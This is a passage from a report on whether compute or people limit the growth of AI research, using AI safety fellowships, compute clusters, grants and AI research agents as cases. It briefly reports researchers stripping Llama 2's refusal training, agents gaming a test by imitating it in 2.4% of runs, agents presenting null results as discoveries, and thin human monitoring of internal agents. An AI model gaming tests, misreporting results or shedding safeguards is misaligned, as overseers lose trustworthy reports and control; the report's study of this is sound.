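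Neither design would include people who never apply. To study them, a programme could list 200 colleges that have never applied, choose 100 at random, and send someone to each to explain how to apply and help with the first application. If more students from those colleges than from the other 100 were doing AI research five years later, the barrier would have been a lack of awareness or of help with applying, and the programme could reach more newcomers without first buying more GPUs.

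## AI safety research as a test case

AI safety is small enough for one person to list most of its organisations, and many newcomers pass through a few training programmes. Several funders also offer compute specifically for safety research. These features make it easier than in machine learning as a whole to see what a newcomer needs at each step, and how much of that is compute.

### How many people work on AI safety

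*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed headcount. Its author found organisations using Google and an AI research tool, then estimated from their websites how many full-time-equivalent staff worked on safety. In September 2025, the list had 68 active technical organisations with about 620 people. Another 45 organisations, with about 490 people, worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

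In 2022 the same author had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. If the technical staff doubled in three years, it grew 26% a year, but a curve fitted to the newer data for 2010 to 2025 gives 21%. The older estimate was probably too low. A commenter pointed out that for 2016 the 2022 version had fewer than 50 technical researchers and the 2025 version more than 100. The author keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, so the 2025 count is probably also too low.

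The list's most obvious gap is in universities. It has only about 130 people in university groups, yet a single compute cluster for safety research, which took applications mainly from professors, had supported around 350 researchers by the end of 2024. Some of those 350 presumably worked on safety only part of the time. A member of one Berkeley centre also commented that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 on the list. The list also overcounts, because it includes Apart Research twice.

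The company figures are also rough. The list shows 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

The number of safety papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. Leading machine learning conferences accepted more than a hundred times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, according to an automated classification of the papers. That is growth of over 90% a year, while 21% annual growth in staff would produce less than a fourfold rise over the same period. Most of the extra papers must therefore come from people outside the listed organisations, from higher output per person, or from work that researchers would not previously have called safety research.

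### From a free notebook to a job

Software engineers who want to move into technical safety research often start with the free course material of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches people to build a small language model and examine its workings. The exercises run in Google Colab. They might then try an experiment on an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters before applying to a programme with a supervisor. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. ARENA also runs an intensive course in London. MATS is a full-time fellowship, mostly in Berkeley and London, that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

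The table shows one possible route. The 100 GPU-hours for a first project are an assumption, priced at late-2026 rents.

| Step | Compute | Who pays for it | Income for the entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-study | One older GPU in a free notebook | Google | None |
| First project on a 7-billion-parameter model | 100 H100-hours, about $300 | The entrant | None |
| MATS, summer 2026, 12 weeks | $12,000 budget, about 4,000 H100-hours | MATS | $15,000 stipend, housing and meals |
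| Research job | Set by the employer | The employer | Salary |

AI safety researchers can produce a meaningful result with a few hundred dollars. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* lists a paper in which Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and two colleagues worked with a budget of that size on Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They reduced its refusal rate to below 1%.

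For this engineer, time costs far more than compute. Three months of unpaid study would cost $15,000 at the rate of the MATS stipend, fifty times the $300 spent on compute for the first project. Doubling GPU rents would add another $300, which would rarely decide whether someone changes career, though it could matter more to someone living on an Indian doctoral stipend.

Compute becomes expensive once a newcomer has a supervisor and a more ambitious project. The MATS summer compute budget is enough to run two H100s for the full 12 weeks. MATS (2026) offered $8,000 a month for the autumn cohort and advertised up to $16,000 a month for technical tracks in winter 2027, enough for about seven H100s. The winter stipend is $6,400 a month, so a technical fellow can spend up to two and a half times their pay on compute. Higher H100 rents explain only a small part of the increase in compute budgets.

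A fellow who finishes without a job loses both the stipend and the compute budget. Few people could pay $16,000 a month to complete a project on their own. Compute grants might therefore do more to keep people in the field between a fellowship and a first job than to bring them into it.

### Seventeen applicants for every place

*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, shows what happened to summer 2026 applicants.

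| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 |
| Went on to a work test or interview | 519 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

MATS had about 17 applicants for every offer, but the figures don't show that more places would have let in most of the roughly 2,000 others. Mentors' teams ranked only 189 people they were willing to consider, 63 more than received offers. Mentors may have stopped ranking once they had enough names, in which case more applicants were suitable.

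They don't show a simple shortage of mentors either. For the winter 2025 cohort, 87 would-be mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows. MATS accepted about 40 mentors and 80 fellows. An advisory board chose the mentors, so some of those it turned down may not have been good enough, and MATS may also have lacked money or space for more fellows. By summer 2026 it had about 100 mentors.

A lack of compute could hurt applicants to MATS, even though no stage of the selection tests whether they own a GPU. For applicants to the empirical track, who would run experiments, research skills make up half the score and machine learning engineering another 17.5%. Applicants also lose up to 40% of their research score if their past research is less relevant to the projects they choose. Someone who has never been able to train a model will find it harder to score well on these measures, and MATS would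 record the low score as weak skills.

Offers went to 5.2% of people who selected the theory track and 6.4% of those who selected the empirical track. Theory needs few GPUs, so it should have been easier to get into if compute were the main obstacle. The comparison does not support the idea that hardware limits the number of fellows, but it is only a rough check because applicants could select several tracks and may have differed in ability.

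Some rejected applicants would probably have done well. In a companion analysis of MATS's selection, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A timed coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. However, mentors rated only the people who got in, so the weak relationship may not hold for all applicants.

### After the programme

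MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. If the 80% applied to all 446 fellows it had supported by early 2026, that would be about 360 people, almost a third of the 2025 headcount. This rate is high, but MATS picks people who already have strong records, and some would have found safety jobs without it.

Respondents to a 2025 alumni survey credited MATS with improving their research skills (32 people), strengthening their CV (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a mentor's reference (21). The analysis of the survey gives these counts in a table, but its text ranks connections above skills. Compute is not among the benefits listed, though the survey may not have offered it as an answer. The sample was small, and satisfied alumni were more likely to reply.

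Jobs look scarcer than training places. According to one estimate from spring 2026, technical safety fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year. At 21% annual growth, the listed technical organisations would add about 130 posts, or one for every 15 to 19 graduates. The real number of graduates per post must be lower, because some people complete more than one fellowship, others return to a degree, and the headcount misses many jobs. But even with three times as many new posts, there would be at least five graduates per post.

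Employers nevertheless struggle to hire. They have too few experienced researchers to supervise beginners, so they look for people who can already work independently, and such people are rare. Many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for. A field can therefore have both a surplus of beginners and a shortage of senior researchers. Cheap compute could help some beginners gain experience faster, but they would still need someone to tell them when an experiment was badly designed.

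### Compute reserved for safety research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, runs the best-known cluster for safety research, with 256 A100s and its own support staff. CAIS (2024) reported that the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers over its lifetime, and that the papers had more than 4,000 citations. Seventy-seven of the papers appeared in 2024.

Running nonstop, the cluster could have supplied at most 29,000 GPU-hours per paper in 2024, ten times the four-GPU month priced at the start of this report. This is a lot for an academic group. The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* sets no limit on a project's GPUs or GPU-hours, and lets the lead researcher add up to four collaborators without special approval.

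Newcomers have found it hard to get access to the cluster on their own. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* describes the application as closed, and as primarily for professors because of limited capacity. The cluster's website later stated that new outside access was restricted to researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. A doctoral student could still join through a supervisor. The published totals don't show how many of the 350 were students, or how many had worked on safety before they got access.

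Researchers who study how models work internally need many GPUs just to load a large model. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That requires at least 11 H100s, and keeping them for a month would cost more than $23,000, even if the researcher used them for only an hour a day.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) addresses this by hosting large open-weight models that many people can share. A researcher writes code that reads or changes the calculations inside a model and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a copy of the model already in memory. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for the project, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NSF notes that the project also uses NAIRR resources.

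Researchers without such access tend to study weaker models. *NDIF*, an abstract about the project's software, reports a survey of 184 recent studies in interpretability, which is research on how models produce their outputs. The models commonly studied scored 40% below leading systems on a widely used test of general knowledge. A shared service can narrow this gap for open-weight models, but not for leading models whose parameters companies keep secret.

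NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. These figures suggest wide use, but a laboratory with one casual user counts the same as one with twenty regular users. The figures also don't show how many users were new to interpretability research.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, offers researchers both money and compute. Its Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems do what people intend. It launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that it also offered £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud. Split evenly among the 60 projects it later funded, the credits would be worth about £83,000 per project.

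More than 800 teams or individuals from 466 institutions applied for alignment research grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60 from a fund that had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. The grants could pay for people, so the programme could create research posts as well as supply GPUs.

Some of the winners came from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study rules and incentives, and they will apply this work to controlling AI. They can presumably do much of this without a GPU. By contrast, two Stanford researchers, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, plan to test a new training method at a larger scale. Because AISI offered grants, compute and expert advice together, its results can't show which of the three attracted applicants.

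Continued funding is less certain. AISI first said applications for another round would open in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. A team that hired a student with its first grant therefore can't count on a second grant.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

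OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had in July 2023, a smaller commitment than a fifth of all its future compute. If the company had 100 units then and later grew to 500, the team's 20 units would be only 4% of the total. The announcement also gave no timetable, so outsiders could not tell how much the team should have received by any given date.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for some time. He also said his team had been "struggling for compute" at times and was finding it harder to do its research. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs.

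Lack of compute clearly contributed to Leike's decision to leave OpenAI, but it may have mattered partly because a company that refuses its safety team GPUs and gives them to product teams also shows that safety is a lower priority. More GPUs might not have kept him if he still thought OpenAI was neglecting safety.

Leike, a leading safety researcher, joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same kind of research. His departure from OpenAI is evidence that compute can affect where a researcher works, but since he stayed in the field, it is not evidence that a shortage of compute drives people out of research.

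OpenAI's experience also shows that cheaper GPUs don't necessarily solve compute shortages inside a company. OpenAI already had far more compute than any university, but its safety team still had to compete with products for it. If GPU prices had halved, OpenAI could have bought more for both or spent all the savings on products. Safety researchers at such companies depend more on how their employer divides its compute than on how much that compute costs.

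### Is compute a cheap way to expand the field?

Supporters of compute subsidies can point out that universities already pay for most of the other costs of research, including professors' salaries, doctoral students' stipends and supervision, and offices. A funder who offers GPUs for safety projects can attract a whole research group without paying any of its members, and the group can start within months.

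Khandelwal and colleagues priced a server with eight A100s at under $200,000. At that price, the servers for a cluster as large as CAIS's would cost at most $6.4 million, or about $18,000 each for 350 researchers, before electricity, networking and support staff. By comparison, the stipend and compute budget for one MATS fellow in summer 2026 came to $27,000 for 12 weeks, before housing, meals, travel and management. If even a fifth of the cluster's users would otherwise have worked outside safety, the hardware would cost about $91,000 per extra safety researcher, less than many researchers earn in a year.

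That fifth is an assumption, and the case for subsidies depends on it. Professors who already study safety will be the first to apply for safety compute. Others may keep their old topic and describe it as safety research. CAIS lists Android malware detection among the work done on its cluster, which is useful security research but not obviously a move into AI safety. CAIS has itself argued that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, so a funder can't assume that every project with "safety" in the title adds to the field.

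The argument for spending on people instead is that researchers can still struggle to enter the field when compute is available. Every MATS fellow gets a compute budget, but the programme makes only 126 offers to 2,203 applicants. After the programme, fellows need employers who can pay them and senior staff who have time to supervise them. Research managers, who keep projects on track and advise junior staff, are particularly scarce. They don't need to be outstanding researchers, so the field could train more of them or recruit them from elsewhere. Extra GPUs don't help if nobody knows how to use them, whereas one good manager can help several beginners do useful work at once.

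MATS's budgets complicate this argument. Halving the maximum compute budget for winter technical fellows would save up to $8,000 a month per fellow, more than another fellow's stipend. MATS evidently prefers to give fellows more compute, or can't find enough extra people and mentors to make expansion worthwhile. It may also have received some of the compute as credits that it can't spend on anything else. MATS appears to consider compute necessary for its fellows to do good work, but people could still be the main limit on the number of fellows.

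On present evidence, shortages of supervisors and jobs limit the number of technical safety researchers more than compute does. Fellowship graduates outnumber new posts by too much for errors in the headcount to explain easily. Compute probably has more effect on what existing researchers can study and on whether academics choose safety over a neighbouring topic. AI systems that do part of the research could change this balance by reducing the need for junior staff or giving each senior researcher more help.

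### Whether cheap compute favours safety

Cheaper compute for everyone would help safety researchers, but it could also make safety a smaller share of AI research, because companies are likely to expand their research more than charities with fixed budgets do.

Suppose 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, and compute is 60% of costs in both groups. In the demand formula from labour economics, let σ be 0.5 for both groups, and let η be 1.5 for companies and 1 for safety funders with fixed budgets. If compute becomes 10% cheaper, demand for capability researchers rises by 6%, or 600 people, and demand for safety researchers rises by 3%, or 30 people. Both groups grow, but the number of capability researchers for each safety researcher rises from 10 to 10.3.

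Safety and capability research require largely the same skills, so someone who learns to train models on cheap GPUs can work in either area. Companies with products to sell have more jobs and usually more money, so even a person who enters through a safety course may later take a capability job. Some safety research also helps companies make better products, for example by making models follow instructions more reliably.

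However, cheap compute may matter most to people outside AI companies. A company that spends billions on data centres will do capability research at almost any plausible GPU price, while a small non-profit may have to drop a project when GPU rental prices double. Safety researchers who study open-weight models can also benefit more when a company releases one than when GPU prices fall.

The share of accepted papers at leading conferences that were about safety rose more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. Computing became cheaper for much of that period, yet safety still grew faster than the rest of the field. But the share was very small at first, and new funding and public concern after ChatGPT may explain most of the rise.

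Whether cheap compute favours safety research depends partly on who receives it. A fall in the market price helps everyone who uses GPUs and saves the largest buyers the most money. A grant restricted to safety research can shift people towards safety if the funder checks what they work on. The worry that cheap compute will also help capability research is therefore a stronger objection to general subsidies than to NDIF or the CAIS cluster.

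### An experiment with the waiting list

The 63 people whom MATS mentors ranked but could not take in summer 2026 are a suitable group for comparing these explanations. A lottery like the one suggested for compute programmes could divide a similar waiting list into three groups. One would get a compute budget, another would get regular meetings with a mentor, and the third would get neither. Three years later, researchers would record who was still in AI research, who worked on safety, and who employed them.

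If compute subsidies expand the field, more people should be working on safety in the compute group than in the group given neither compute nor mentoring. If supervision matters more, the mentored group should do better than the compute group. If cheap compute mainly helps capability research, the compute group should contain more AI researchers but no more safety researchers. To test whether the number of jobs is the real limit, MATS would also have to offer some people a paid post for a year.

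A single waiting list is too small, because with 21 people in each group the study could reliably detect only differences of more than 40 percentage points. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so three years of similar lists would provide about 190 people per group and reduce the detectable difference to around 14 points. Compute budgets of $12,000 each for 190 people would cost about $2.3 million.

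Existing records could give an earlier answer, because when CAIS restricted new access to its cluster, some research groups kept their GPUs and others could not get any. CAIS could compare groups that applied shortly before the restriction with similar groups that applied shortly after, counting their new students and later safety papers. If the groups without access recruited just as many students to safety, a lack of compute probably had not limited their recruiting. If they moved to other topics, the restriction reduced the number of safety researchers, even though all of them stayed in AI.

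## How far research capacity can grow

A government with enough money could double its researchers' GPUs much faster than it could train twice as many researchers. The amount of extra research those GPUs would produce depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between compute and people (σ), which nobody has measured well. The calculation has also changed since 2025 because compute can now run AI systems that do some of the researchers' work.

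### More compute for the same researchers

Take the production function from labour economics and give researchers and compute equal weight:

Y = [0.5L^ρ + 0.5K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If the number of researchers stays at 1 and only compute (K) increases, output is Y = 2K/(K + 1) when σ = 0.5 and Y = (0.5 + 0.5√K)² when σ = 2.

| Compute | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
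|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

Doubling compute raises output by 33% in one case and 46% in the other, so σ hardly matters for a modest purchase of GPUs. For very large increases, σ is the most important factor. When it is 0.5, no amount of compute can more than double output, because the researchers run out of time to design experiments and interpret them. If researchers had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the limit would be five times the original output.

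The value of recruiting more researchers also depends on σ. At the starting point, 10% more researchers would raise output by about 5% whether σ is 0.5 or 2. Once compute has grown tenfold, the same increase would raise output by 9% if σ is 0.5 but only 2.4% if σ is 2. Abundant compute therefore strengthens the case for training more researchers if σ is low and weakens it if σ is high.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

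In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to pay and the companies used more of it per employee. Based on how strongly compute per employee responded to the change in relative price, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute replaces people easily.

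Whitfill and Wu then measured the compute input differently. A company that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so they counted the experiments each company could run at close to the size of its leading models. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra experiments are useless without extra researchers. If compute and researchers are weighted equally, doubling the compute input would raise output by 47% under the first estimate and by nothing if the value is zero.

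The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell relative to pay, while the price of a leading-scale experiment rose faster than pay. Experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Meanwhile, the share of spending that went to staff fell. A company that spends a growing share of its money on something is probably using it to replace something else if its price is falling, but probably can't do without it if its price is rising.

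The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of leading-scale experiments is the same for every company and year. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the estimate of σ comes from how staff numbers moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed. Their staff numbers also count all employees, including salespeople.

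*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's ratio would put research at a quarter of the total. The two sources may separate research from training differently. An error of the same size every year would not affect σ, but nobody knows whether the ratio was stable.

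The higher estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated this price differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is just below 1, the value that separates the capped case from the uncapped one, although the margin of error includes 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

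Companies could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra people or extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. But in the table, doubling compute alone increases progress by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about ten times the compute would be better, because the answers would be 82% and 333%.

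### Duplicated work, supervision and peer review

The production function assumes constant returns to scale, which ignores duplicated work. If 50 groups each choose one of 100 promising ideas at random, they will cover about 40 different ideas on average. With 100 groups, they will cover about 63, so doubling the field raises the number of ideas tested by only about 60%. Some duplication is useful because it exposes mistakes, but rival groups that pursue the same result in secret get little of that benefit.

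Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising total research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1. They have not yet estimated λ, but if it were 0.5, doubling both inputs would speed up progress by 41% instead of 100%. For σ = 0.5, the ceiling would drop from 2 to 1.41.

Supervision is another limit, as the shortage of senior staff in AI safety suggests. AI companies have met a similar limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's AI model Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. By Amdahl's law, if review takes a fifth of a project's time and everything else becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 3.6 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

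Peer review limits how much research other people can find and trust. If each of the 21,575 papers that NeurIPS received in 2025 needed four reviews of five hours, reviewing them would have taken about 430,000 hours, or 240 people working full time for a year. Reviewers are mostly researchers, so reviewing takes time away from their own research. If cheap compute let each researcher write twice as many papers, each would also have twice as much reviewing to do.

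*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes conference reviewing as overstretched because submissions have outgrown the supply of qualified reviewers. Automated matching sends many papers to reviewers who are inexperienced or know little about the topic. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Kirgis and colleagues expect AI-generated submissions to make reviewing worse.

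Newcomers suffer much of this harm because employers and training programmes look at publications. Suppose a newcomer's paper is good enough to be accepted half the time. One in four people with such a paper will be rejected twice in a row, which can easily take a year. Two rejections make little difference to an established researcher with ten papers under review.

### Compute that does research work

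In these calculations, compute is used only to run experiments. Compute can also run AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can plan and carry out research tasks. Compute used this way adds to L instead of K.

Suppose one unit of compute can run agents that do the work of one unit of researchers. A group with one unit of researchers and ten of compute would then produce the most by using 4.5 units of compute for agents and 5.5 for experiments. At σ = 0.5, its output would be 5.5, about three times the 1.82 it would get from using all ten for experiments. Its output would also no longer be capped at 2, because the group could keep adding agents and experiments together.

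This example assumes that agents can do everything a researcher does. If some tasks still need a person, research capacity again has a ceiling, which depends on how much of the work those tasks make up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let AI do more work per unit of compute, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. If research needs both the tasks AI can do and those only people can do, efficiency alone cannot remove the ceiling.

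Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), and means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully on its own. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

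These figures come from Anthropic and are based on Slack messages and other internal records that outsiders can't check. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. Even if the figures are accurate, they describe tasks rather than people. A company in which AI leads a quarter of the work may need fewer researchers, or it may do more research with the same number. The 30,000 agents can't be counted as 30,000 researchers, because many of them may be doing small pieces of the same job.

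The agents also get little human supervision. An automated system flags about 100,000 records of their activity a week for a further automated check, and people see about 50 of them. This may be enough to catch dangerous behaviour, which is the system's purpose, but it would not catch ordinary scientific mistakes reliably.

A partial outside check came in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very unsure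 of that number. Staff said they mostly used AI as an assistant.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. But Amdahl's law predicts a large gap between how much individuals speed up and how much the company does, so the employees could be partly right about their own tasks even if the company's progress has sped up far less.

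Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR had found most useful out of the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is still more credible than a company's account of itself, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

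### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

AI agents do best when a computer can score the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to fix ten known faults in AI models, such as flattering the user or inventing facts. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them on a small open-weight model. Each test used about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum so they could build on each other's work instead of repeating it.

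Chen, Wen and Kirchner also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for fixing one of the faults. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

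The comparison was unfair, as the paper acknowledges. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which is most of what researchers do. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, and the highest of that many noisy scores will be partly due to luck. Luck can't explain all of it, because the agents' best methods also reduced the faults on tests the agents had not been trying to improve on and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents cheated in 2.4% of runs, for example by building training data to imitate the test, and the study excluded those runs.

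The cost difference is large enough to matter even if the comparison is biased towards the agents. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. At late-2026 rents, an H200 costs $6.88 an hour, more than the agent using it. Running five agents with a GPU each for the full 48 hours would cost about $2,600, less than a third of the price of renting four H100s for a month.

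Agents did much worse on questions that have no score. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agent's results as if they were conference papers under review.

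The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but then tested them on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented that as a discovery. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They also stopped after using less than half of their budget.

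Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's writing and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

Together these experiments suggest that in mid-2026 compute could provide labour for well-defined tasks but not the judgement to choose a good question or abandon a bad approach. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose dividing the work accordingly, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for methods and people refining the best ones. If that is right, experienced researchers become more valuable as agents become cheaper, because agents can't yet replace their judgement.

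### Whether research could speed itself up

If AI improves AI research, the better AI that results can improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or more chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and multiply three quantities:

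- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows (about 1)
- how much research effort grows for each extra point of capability (unknown)
- how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient (about 6.5)

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point of capability would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). The paper compares this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points over the same period, which implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point.

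The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true average is probably below 9%. But that average covers more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI would not have done that unless it thought the agents were becoming much more useful, though the share may have started near zero.

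If the loop stays below the threshold, research capacity can still grow quickly, but only while companies keep adding people or compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Under the labour-demand formula, staff numbers can rise with compute even if compute replaces some researchers, provided that companies want enough extra research. But most of this hiring happened before agents could do much research, so it is a poor guide to what companies will do next.

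### One person with a team of agents

AI agents could let someone outside a laboratory do work that used to need a team. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A physicist who wants to study neural networks might no longer need to spend two years becoming a good programmer. Agents reduce T, the cost of a researcher's training, in the entry condition V > T + pm.

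Many individuals can afford to run an agent at $4 an hour. The $8,500 it costs to rent four H100s for a month would keep about three agents running day and night for the same month. Chen, Wen and Kirchner have also published their code, so a newcomer could start from a system that already works.

But an outsider with three agents competes with companies that have tens of thousands. At the same $4 an hour, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would cost over $1 billion a year, although the company presumably runs its own models for less than the retail price. Unequal access to compute could therefore lead to unequal access to labour. If agents let everyone write more papers, employers may also expect more papers from applicants, just as they may expect more experiments when GPUs become cheap.

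Agents are also weakest at the same parts of research as newcomers. A beginner who can't tell whether a dataset is too small to settle a question will not notice when an agent uses one that is too small. An experienced economist or biologist who moves into AI research already knows what a convincing result looks like and mainly lacks programming skills. Agents probably help such people enter the field more than they help students.

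### Fewer tasks to learn on

Junior researchers often earn their positions by doing the engineering for a senior colleague's idea, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed that part of the research on their own. Students also learn by reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced results on one benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered it fifteen months later. Laboratories therefore have less reason to pay students to reproduce results, though students can still do so for practice.

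Suppose a student takes up five hours of a supervisor's time a week and saves the supervisor eight. The supervisor gains three hours, and the student gets trained. If an AI agent saves the same eight hours and needs only two hours of checking, the supervisor gains six. Choosing the student then means giving up three hours a week, which makes sense only if someone values the training for its own sake. Universities exist partly to train people. A company has less reason to, because the people it trains can leave for a rival.

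A fall in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of experienced researchers, just as the number of biology doctorates kept rising for years after the National Institutes of Health budget stopped growing. A field with 1,000 senior researchers that loses 50 a year needs 50 juniors a year to replace them. If it trains only 25, it will have 125 fewer senior researchers five years after the smaller groups start to reach senior posts. Agents may be able to do senior work by then, but a field that stops training people would depend on it.

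Data on young workers in general are consistent with this worry. An August 2026 update of a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update found no widespread displacement of workers by AI.

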